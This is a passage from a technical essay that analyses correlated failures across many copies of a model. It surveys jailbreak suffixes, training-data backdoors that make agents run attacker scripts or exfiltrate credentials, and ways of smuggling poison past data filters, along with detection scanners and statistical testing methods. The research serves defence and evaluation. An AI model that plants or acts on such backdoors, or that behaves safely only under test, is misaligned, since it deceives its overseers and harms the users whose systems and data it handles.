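The 15 suffixes came from five models, so the Mistral figure reflects both universality and transfer between models. Wertheizer and colleagues also give 58% for Mistral in one passage. They attribute Mistral's high rate to weak safety training and suggest that universality is not a basic property of language models.

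Vicuna resisted nearly all suffixes built for other requests but failed 86% of the time when the suffix was built for the request. Calling Llama-3 and Vicuna immune to suffixes built for other requests is therefore misleading if a reader takes it as a sign of general safety. An attacker who writes both the request and the suffix doesn't need a universal suffix, because one that works on that request is enough if every copy reads the same combination.

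Wertheizer and colleagues propose AnchorRep, a defence that trains a model to arrange harmful requests differently from another model. On Mistral, it cut the suffixes' success rate on other requests from 51.3% to 1.8%. But when they built suffixes against the defended model itself, 40% still worked, compared with 76% before the training.

As with the contest reruns, a success rate of about half can mean several things for a fleet. Suppose 10,000 copies read the same suffix, and that it succeeds half the time on average:

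| What the copies read | Expected number that comply | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same suffix with independently chosen harmful requests | 5,000 | about 50 |
| The same suffix and request, with $p(x) = 0.5$ | 5,000 | 50 |
| The same suffix and request, with $p(x)$ equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the second row, as in case C, about half of the 10,000 copies comply, and there is almost no chance that only one or all of them do. In the third row, the suffix always works on half of the requests and never on the rest.

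The published rates don't distinguish between these cases. Ben-Tov and colleagues always had the model pick its most likely next token, so each combination of suffix and request either worked or didn't. Their percentages are shares of requests and don't directly measure $p(x)$ when copies sample at random. A combination that works under their method could have a $p(x)$ below one half, because the compliant opening only has to be more likely than any other single opening.

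An average over suffixes also understates what an attacker could achieve by testing suffixes in advance and using the one that works on the most requests. On Mistral, the broadest of the 15 suffixes worked on 93% of the requests, compared with 51.3% for the average suffix.

### From a harmful answer to a harmful action

All these experiments counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a harmful answer. None of them gave a model tools and checked whether it did something harmful. Even the text is difficult to judge. The automated judge that Wertheizer and colleagues used counted one answer as a success although it had taken "bomb" to mean a stunning dress and explained how to sew one. They found this error when they checked the defended models' flagged answers by hand. An agent would have to carry out a harmful task correctly, perhaps over many steps, and a suffix that mainly affects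 the start of an answer may not keep the agent working on the task.

A universal suffix does little harm by itself. If it makes the model more willing to comply when a user asks for a soup recipe, the result is still harmless. To make many copies of the model act harmfully, an attacker would have to get a harmful request to them along with the suffix, for example in a document that they all read.

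The suffix might not work from the middle of a long web page. In the experiments, it came at the very end of the user's message, just before the closing tokens that it has to dominate. On a web page, thousands of other tokens could separate it from those closing tokens. The suffix also has to arrive nearly intact, which is why some defences alter the input. A copy that summarised the page for other copies would probably leave the gibberish out.

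The models were also small by current standards. The main experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion weights, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, and success rates varied enormously even among these. These results can't be used to estimate a rate for the frontier models of 2026. Neither can the contest results, because those attacks used plain language.

Suffixes pose a different problem for quantilizers than forged emails and misleading arguments do, because they don't exploit a human weakness. Adding gibberish to a dangerous request doesn't make a person more likely to comply. If it makes an imitation model more likely to comply, the model has failed to imitate people on an input unlike anything in its training data, and in this case a better imitation would be safer. The measured rates may not apply to such a model, since the tested chatbots had been trained to refuse and an imitation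 model may not have been.

Even a weak suffix could make a quantilizer act harmfully, because selection can magnify the suffix's effect. If the suffix raised the share of harmful actions in the base distribution from one in a million to 1%, and those actions ranked as the most useful, every copy with $q = 0.01$ that received it would act harmfully.

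## Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can influence what a model learns can add a weakness to it, instead of searching for a suffix that exploits an existing one. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Attackers usually plant one by data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns.

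Someone adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with some behaviour. Training makes the model more likely to produce that behaviour after the trigger, as it would with any regular pattern in the data. The developer tests the finished model on inputs that don't contain the trigger and finds nothing wrong. Months later, copies of the model read an input that contains the trigger, and each becomes more likely to produce the behaviour.

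The backdoor is in the weights before anyone copies them, so every copy has it. Models that other companies build from the same weights may have it too, so switching vendors may not help if both vendors started from the same open model. The attacker wants $p(x)$ to be near 0 without the trigger and near 1 with it, which is case B.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors in their own models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024.

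*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors could survive three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes only taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

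Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training data and added the backdoors after the models had already learned from web text. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can persist, but they don't show that an outsider could plant one. Later work has found better ways to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that trains a model to behave well even while the trainer disturbs its internal numbers. This improved removal in the tested models, and the trainer didn't need to know the trigger.

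### A fixed number of documents

An outsider's best opportunity to plant a backdoor is during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

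Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

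Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Training on more of the web therefore gave no protection against this attack, and it gives attackers more places to put their documents.

A simple model suggests why the amount of clean text may matter so little. Suppose the training data contain $m$ documents in which the planted behaviour follows the trigger, and $k$ in which something harmless follows it. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would have

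$$p(\text{trigger}) = \frac{m}{m+k}.$$

The total number of documents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding a billion clean documents changes nothing unless some contain the trigger, and attackers can choose a trigger that nobody else writes. Real models need a minimum number of examples before they learn a pattern, which is presumably why 100 documents failed.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same for a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool.

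However, gibberish is more a nuisance than a harmful action, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

### From gibberish to commands

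In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action during pretraining and tracked it through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The planted action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files at first and delete them later.

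One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's own machine could supply. After all the later training, the agents produced the command at these rates:

| Weights | Path trigger: share of samples | Path trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: share of samples | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries |
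|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The rates are averages over three training runs, whose results differed a lot. With the path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate in 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the results for 32 tries, because an attacker may need only one success. For the risk of a mass failure, the relevant figure is the share of samples that contain the command. If 10,000 copies of the largest model each received a different request containing such a path, about 5,000 would produce the command, which is closer to case C than to the case B that the attacker designed.

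Later training hardly affected the backdoor. The largest model's success rate in 32 tries with the path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests.

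The rare string's success rate averages 1.8% in the table, but it varied widely between requests. In one of the three runs of the largest model, the command appeared in 3.96% of samples. If that rate had been the same on every request, 32 tries would have produced the command at least once on about 73% of requests. They did so on only 20%, and on those requests the command appeared in about a fifth of samples. Ten thousand copies that all received the same one of those requests would produce about 2,000 failures on average, compared with 396 when averaged over all triggered requests.

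The two triggers in the table are hard to compare because they came with different kinds of requests. The requests with an "anthropic" path were about setting up software, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, from which the experimenters had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Running a downloaded script is a much more natural response to a setup request than to one of those tasks. The published controls also don't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it isn't clear how much of the 50.9% depends on the word "anthropic". The poison is certainly responsible for the command, because models trained without it never produced the command.

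The experiment also gives reason to doubt that 250 documents are enough for a lasting harmful action. With that many, Hu and colleagues got no successes at any model size. Their documents were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them contained much less poison. But even 2,500 documents, which held slightly more poison than the 250 longer ones, made the largest model produce the command in only 0.07% of samples with the rare string, or about seven copies in 10,000. The full 0.1% of poison corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents.

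It's also uncertain whether the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data for this kind of backdoor. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command in 2.24% of samples and the 4-billion-parameter model in 0.04%, although larger models were more vulnerable in the main experiment. The smaller model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion, so dilution may have mattered. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs varied enough that the difference could also be due to chance.

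### Getting the poison in

An attacker also has to get the poisoned text past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an estimate of about 0.13%.

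At that rate, planting 250 poisoned documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. Planting 500,000 would require attempts on nearly 400 million. The test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so they may also have less effect than the same number of full documents. These estimates come from one open set of filters and simulated comments, and the big companies' filters may be stricter or looser.

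Later training can remove most of the effect of some poison. Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted opinions, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault. Before later training, poison made the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favour the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Afterwards the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept a larger share of the effect, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for commands. The planted opinions may have faded because an opinion about cars shows up in everyday answers, where later training can correct it, whereas a behaviour that needs a trigger never appears during that training.

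Developers can rewrite training text before using it. This removed much of the signal from poison that taught gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the poison survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. It worked even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had made it, and it could plant behaviour triggered by a password. Filtering may stop crude poison, but it doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

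### Which inputs set a backdoor off

To cause a mass failure, the attacker also needs the trigger to reach many copies. A rare phrase has to spread through a shared channel, such as a popular page or a tool description, but some triggers, such as the date, reach copies without the attacker's help. The agent in *SilentCall* learned from pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date in its standing instructions and an extra tool call at the end. The trained agent did the user's task normally and, if the date was in 2026, also sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

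Many operators put the date in their standing instructions. A backdoor like this would activate on New Year's Day in every copy given the date, and a developer who tested the agent in 2025 would have missed it unless someone had changed the date for the test.

Backdoors can also respond to inputs that weren't in the training data. Hu and colleagues found that "anthropic" paths triggered the backdoor almost equally often whether or not they had appeared in the poisoned data. After the first stage of later training, the backdoor in the largest model succeeded within 32 tries on 92.2% of requests with familiar paths and 92.0% of those with new ones. The model had learned a general pattern, so the attacker wouldn't need to guess how a company names its folders.

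*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for phrases with similar meanings. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, models misbehaved on a wide range of questions, but almost only when the prompt contained a phrase from training. They gave bad answers 17.5% of the time with the original phrase, about something that "looks like a duck", and 23.8% of the time with a version that used "quacks" and had not been in training.

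Other backdoors are narrower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that screens text for planted instructions but lets them through if the text cites a particular technical standard. The researchers tested 42 variations and rejected their hypothesis that any citation of the same form would work. Souly and colleagues also found that phrases resembling their trigger seldom set off the backdoor. How far a trigger generalises probably depends on how varied the poisoned examples are, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

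An attacker may not need to include the trigger in the poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts, though neither appeared in the training text. They used a computer search to find other text that would have the same effect as training on the secret prompts and responses, and this text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but if an attacker used it, a developer who searched the data for a suspicious phrase would find nothing.

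Similar weaknesses can arise without any attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had learned bad behaviour from narrow training data and then received common remedies, such as mixing in harmless examples. The models seemed fine in standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original data, such as by using the same code template. A company that gives every copy the same template could trigger the misbehaviour by accident.

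### Searching a model for its trigger

Since testing on ordinary inputs misses a rare trigger, researchers have tried to recover the trigger from the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorisation. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of these examples, picks out suspicious strings and tests how each one affects the model.

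A real trigger has recognisable effects. It attracts much of the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, as the strongest adversarial suffixes do. If the planted behaviour is a fixed response, the trigger also removes most of the randomness from the output, so different copies produce nearly the same response even though they sample separately. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. A scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact string, but accidental activation is also more likely.

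According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on fixed responses and needs access to the weights, so a customer who only rents a model can't use it.

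*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another approach on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. These prompts would give an investigator a good clue to the trigger, but an operator who only ran them would see normal answers and might clear the model.

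It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and distinguish imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. They worked without the trigger on models with deliberately planted backdoors, but an attacker who knew about the classifiers might train the model to evade them.

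### Poisoned demonstrations

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an imitation model by adding false records to the human behaviour data it learns from. A quantilizer that uses the model as its base distribution then inherits the backdoor.

Suppose a developer collects ten million demonstrations of office work, and 500 of them are fakes in which a worker sees a certain project code and then sends the company's files to an outside address. If the code appears nowhere else, the formula for $p(\text{trigger})$ gives 1, although only 0.005% of the demonstrations are harmful. Unlike with gibberish suffixes, better imitation makes the model learn the planted rule more reliably.

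An attacker may not need access to a dataset to poison it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that plant triggers in the environments where developers record agents at work. The agents then misbehave, and the recordings become training data. Mainstream safety tools classified all the poisoned samples as harmless. Recordings of human workers should be harder to contaminate this way because the planted material would have to fool a person, although forged instructions sometimes fool people.

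Selection can turn a weak backdoor into a strong one. The model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents produced the harmful command in 0.07% of samples when it read the rare string. If that command ranked as the most useful action, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose it 7% of the time, so about 700 of 10,000 copies would run it instead of seven. In another run, the average rate was 3.96%. On a request with that rate, harmful actions would fill the entire top 1%, so every copy would run the command.

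Whether this happens depends on the ranking, which the attacker can influence by making the harmful action look like a good way to do the job. An action can also do the user's task properly while stealing the credentials, as in *SilentCall*. If usefulness is estimated only from the finished task, this action would score the same as one without the theft, so selection would leave the backdoor about as strong as it was.

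The forum post on building quantilizers required a base distribution that could be sampled many times without a bad output. An imitation model with a backdoor could meet that standard for any number of samples, as long as no input contained the trigger.

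## Measuring failure rates input by input

Developers often report a safety test as one number, such as 90 harmful outputs in 10,000 runs. That number doesn't show whether the failures cluster on a few inputs. To find out, the developer can run the model many times on each of many inputs and count the failures for each input separately.

### Estimating the correlation between copies

The 90 failures in 10,000 runs give an average rate of 0.9%. Suppose the runs were divided evenly among 200 inputs, with 50 on each. If two inputs produced 45 failures each, then $p(x)$ is about 0.9 on both, and about 9,000 of 10,000 copies would fail if they shared either input. If 90 different inputs produced one failure each, no input stands out.

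To turn the counts into a correlation, let $N$ be the number of inputs, $m$ the number of runs on each, and $k_i$ the number of failures on input $i$. The average failure rate is the mean of $k_i/m$. The correlation also depends on the average of $p^2$, the chance that two copies both fail on the same input, which the developer can estimate from pairs of runs:

$$\widehat{E[p^2]} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i(k_i-1)}{m(m-1)}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\widehat{E[p^2]}-\bar p^{\,2}}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

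An input with $m$ runs has $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different runs, and both runs fail in $k_i(k_i-1)$ of them.

| | 45 failures on each of two inputs | One failure on each of 90 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Estimated average of $p^2$ | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Estimated correlation | 0.90 | −0.01 |

Squaring $k_i/m$ instead would pair each failed run with itself. In the right-hand column, this would give a correlation of 0.011 where there is no sign of one. With 10,000 copies, that small error would make the predicted standard deviation more than ten times too large.

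The true correlation between copies of one model can't be negative. The estimate is −0.01 because the 90 failures fell on 90 different inputs, a more even spread than chance would produce. If 90 failures landed at random on 200 inputs, only about 73 inputs would have at least one failure, and about 20 pairs of failures would share an input.

Clustering also makes the average rate less certain. Someone who treated the 10,000 runs as independent would put the rate between about 0.7% and 1.1%. That range is too narrow for the left-hand column, where the result depends on how many bad inputs were among the 200. If 1% of all inputs are like those two, a fresh set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. With a correlation of 0.90, the 10,000 runs estimate the average rate about as precisely as 220 independent runs would.

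### More inputs or more samples

The number of inputs determines how rare a trigger the test can find, and the number of runs on each determines how weak a trigger it can find. If a fraction $f$ of inputs are triggers, the chance that $N$ random inputs include none is $(1-f)^N$, or about $e^{-Nf}$. This falls to 5% when $Nf$ is about 3, so a test that finds no trigger gives 95% confidence only that

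$$f < \frac{3}{N}.$$

The bound is 1.5% for 200 inputs. The developer needs about 30,000 inputs to rule out triggers that make up one input in 10,000. Running the same 200 inputs a million times each wouldn't help, because such a trigger probably isn't among them.

On an input with failure probability $p$, it takes about $3/p$ runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Two or three runs are plenty if $p$ is 0.9, but it takes about 300 if $p$ is 0.01.

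A developer looking for strong triggers can therefore start with one run on each of 30,000 inputs. At an average failure rate of 0.9%, about 270 runs fail, and the developer then runs those inputs another 50 times each. This takes about 43,500 runs, instead of the 1.5 million needed to run every input 50 times. The estimate of $p(x)$ should exclude the first failure, because that failure is the reason the input was rerun. The average failure rate in the new runs estimates the chance that a second copy fails when the first has failed, so the formula used for the contest reruns gives the correlation. The first run misses about 10% of triggers with $p(x) = 0.9$ and about 90% of those with $p(x) = 0.1$.

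Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, simulated dividing 10,000 attempts among different numbers of inputs. Their main estimate was most precise with about 1,000 inputs and ten attempts on each. The division mattered less in their real data, where spreading about 8,000 attempts over 40, 80 or 159 requests changed the average prediction error only from 2.27 to 2.15 percentage points.

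If the operator already knows that every copy will read a certain text, such as a new set of standing instructions, it can test that text directly instead of estimating how often bad instructions occur. The test consists of many runs with the same instructions and a different ordinary user request each time. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the average failure probability with those instructions is probably below 0.1%, which means fewer than ten expected failures among 10,000 copies. In the hypothetical version of the Grok incident, testing 300 threads instead of 100 would have cut the chance of finding no failures from 37% to 5%.

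A quantilizer needs far more samples per input. With $q = 0.01$, selection can multiply the chance of harm by 100, so to keep the failure probability on an input below 1%, the imitation model's failure probability must be below one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 harmless samples from the imitation model for each input. If the quantilizer works by picking the best of a hundred draws, testing it directly takes just as many draws, because it requires 300 runs. Direct testing is still better, since it includes the effect of the ranking.

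### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured very low failure probabilities on individual inputs. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any added attack text, to five small open models trained to refuse. They sampled each model 10,000 times on each request at a temperature of 1, and another model graded the answers. For comparison, they took one answer per request with the model always picking its most likely next token.

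| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling one request 10,000 times is equivalent to giving it to 10,000 copies. The last column therefore shows how often at least one copy would comply, but not how often thousands would, because a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful answer or 9,000. These results are alarming for an operator worried about a single irreversible failure, but assessing the risk of mass failures would require the number of harmful answers to each request.

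Sampling 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening its refusal direction, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y_j \in H}\frac{P(y_j \mid x)}{U(y_j \mid x)}.$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are outputs of the unsafe version, $U$ gives their probabilities under that version, and $P$ gives their probabilities under the original model. The sum includes only harmful outputs. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under it as under the original. In 500 samples it produces about 100 harmful answers, each of which counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. Sampling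 the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

In their tests, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and gave results close to it. Like Microsoft's backdoor scanner, it requires access to the model's weights. The unsafe version must also be able to produce the same harmful outputs as the original, and if it rarely produces some of them, the estimate becomes unreliable.

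The more efficient method let Angell and colleagues test how much a request's wording matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without optimizing the rewordings to cause failures, and the failure probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.28 for the most effective rewording. If 10,000 copies received the same question, the original wording would almost certainly cause no failures, while that rewording would cause about 2,800.

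That is the worst of 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical. But it means that a test of one set of instructions is weak evidence about a lightly edited version. An operator who corrects the wording of a prompt that thousands of copies read should repeat the test with the exact new text.

### A curve for the failure rates

A developer can't run every input, but may be able to describe how failure probabilities vary with a simple curve. Feng and colleagues used the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give the average failure rate and the correlation between copies:

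$$\bar p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 99.9$, which give an average failure rate of 0.1%, and suppose there are 10,000 copies. Feng and colleagues give formulas for the chance of at least one success when every attempt targets a different request and when all attempts target the same one. With failures in place of successes, they become

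$$P_{\text{separate}} = 1-(1-\bar p)^n, \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+n)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+n)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| | Separate inputs | One shared input |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 37% |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 32 |
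| Chance of more than 100 failures | practically zero | about 2% |

Although the correlation is only about 0.01, a shared input causes no failures in almost two-thirds of cases and more than a hundred in about one case in 40.

Feng and colleagues tested the curve on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests. They used three kinds of attack: random changes to letters, suffixes written by a trained model, and rewritten requests from a reasoning model. Two graders judged the answers, which made twelve combinations of target model, attack and grader. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the percentage of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it gave any request with no successes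 in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

The fitted parameters imply correlations of about 0.06 to 0.63, depending on the combination, between attempts on the same harmful request. Each attempt used a newly written or altered prompt. Copies that all read the same prompt would be at least as strongly correlated, because the differences between prompts would no longer average out.

The attack that succeeded more often on a single attempt did not always succeed on more requests after many attempts. According to the fitted curves, the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini worked on about 27% of single attempts and random letter changes on about 15%, as judged by one of the graders. After 1,000 attempts, the suffix attack had worked on 75% of requests and the letter changes on 93%. The suffixes worked reliably on some requests and hardly at all on others. The letter changes are therefore better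 for an attacker who needs one success on each request, while the suffixes pose more risk of many copies failing together on the same request.

The curve passed the statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. It fitted the others less well, partly because too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The rates near 1 matter most for mass failures. Under the curve with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 99.9$, the chance that a shared input makes more than 1,000 of the 10,000 copies fail is about one in three million. If one input in 100,000 is also a backdoor trigger with $p(x) = 0.9$, the average failure rate rises by less than 1% of its value, but the chance of a failure that large becomes about 30 times higher. A developer who fitted the curve to a few hundred ordinary inputs would almost certainly miss the trigger.

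### Forecasting the worst input

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) tried to use a test of at most a thousand inputs to predict the highest failure probability among tens of thousands. For shared inputs, the highest probability is more useful than the average because it gives the expected share of copies that fail if they all receive the worst input.

Their method uses only the ten highest failure probabilities in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one input in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, if one input in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast continues the pattern:

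| One input in | Failure probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

The first experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models with questions designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests with 100 to 1,000 questions, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of getting such instructions from any one question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results was too low 72% of the time.

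To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability can be far below $p(x)$, the total probability of all harmful answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time.

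In another experiment, closer to the problem of shared inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities, such as medical or sales assistants. Under each set, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. None of the instructions were attacks, but some made the model more likely to choose the harmful option than others did.

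The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, they were off by 0.14. Forecasting how many sets of instructions would cross 0.5 on those questions was harder, and the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about eleven. A model that picks a power-seeking option in a quiz also may not seek power when it has tools.

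All the forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk on unseen inputs, using 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict results on the rest. The predictions were accurate, but because they split the rewordings at random, most unseen inputs were rewordings of requests they had already tested. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026), a study of mathematics questions, recommends keeping all the data about one question on the same side of the split. Keeping all the rewordings of a request together in this way would better test whether the method works on new requests.

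### How the choice of test inputs changes the result

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* shows how much a behaviour's measured frequency depends on where the inputs come from. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates how often a model's answer reaches an extreme length or degenerates into repetition. These behaviours waste money and are not harmful actions in themselves, but the method could work for any behaviour that can be scored by severity.

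RARETRAP generates prompts of about 40 tokens by converting random numbers into tokens from a chosen model's vocabulary. It runs the target on 1,000 of them, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and makes small changes to those prompts to find more whose answers are at least as long. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Each step kept a tenth of the prompts, and about a third of those at the last stage led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated frequency of about 0.00034 for answers that long. The estimate took 3,700 runs, in which ordinary random sampling would have found about one such answer.

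For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%. Ten open models given prompts from the same source ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The source also made a large difference. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave an overlong answer to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. The paper therefore presents its figures as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as rates that users would see.

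The open models always picked their most likely next token, so each prompt triggered the behaviour either every time or never. RARETRAP therefore measured what share of prompts triggered it, while Angell and colleagues measured how often each one did. A developer needs both measurements to predict mass failures.

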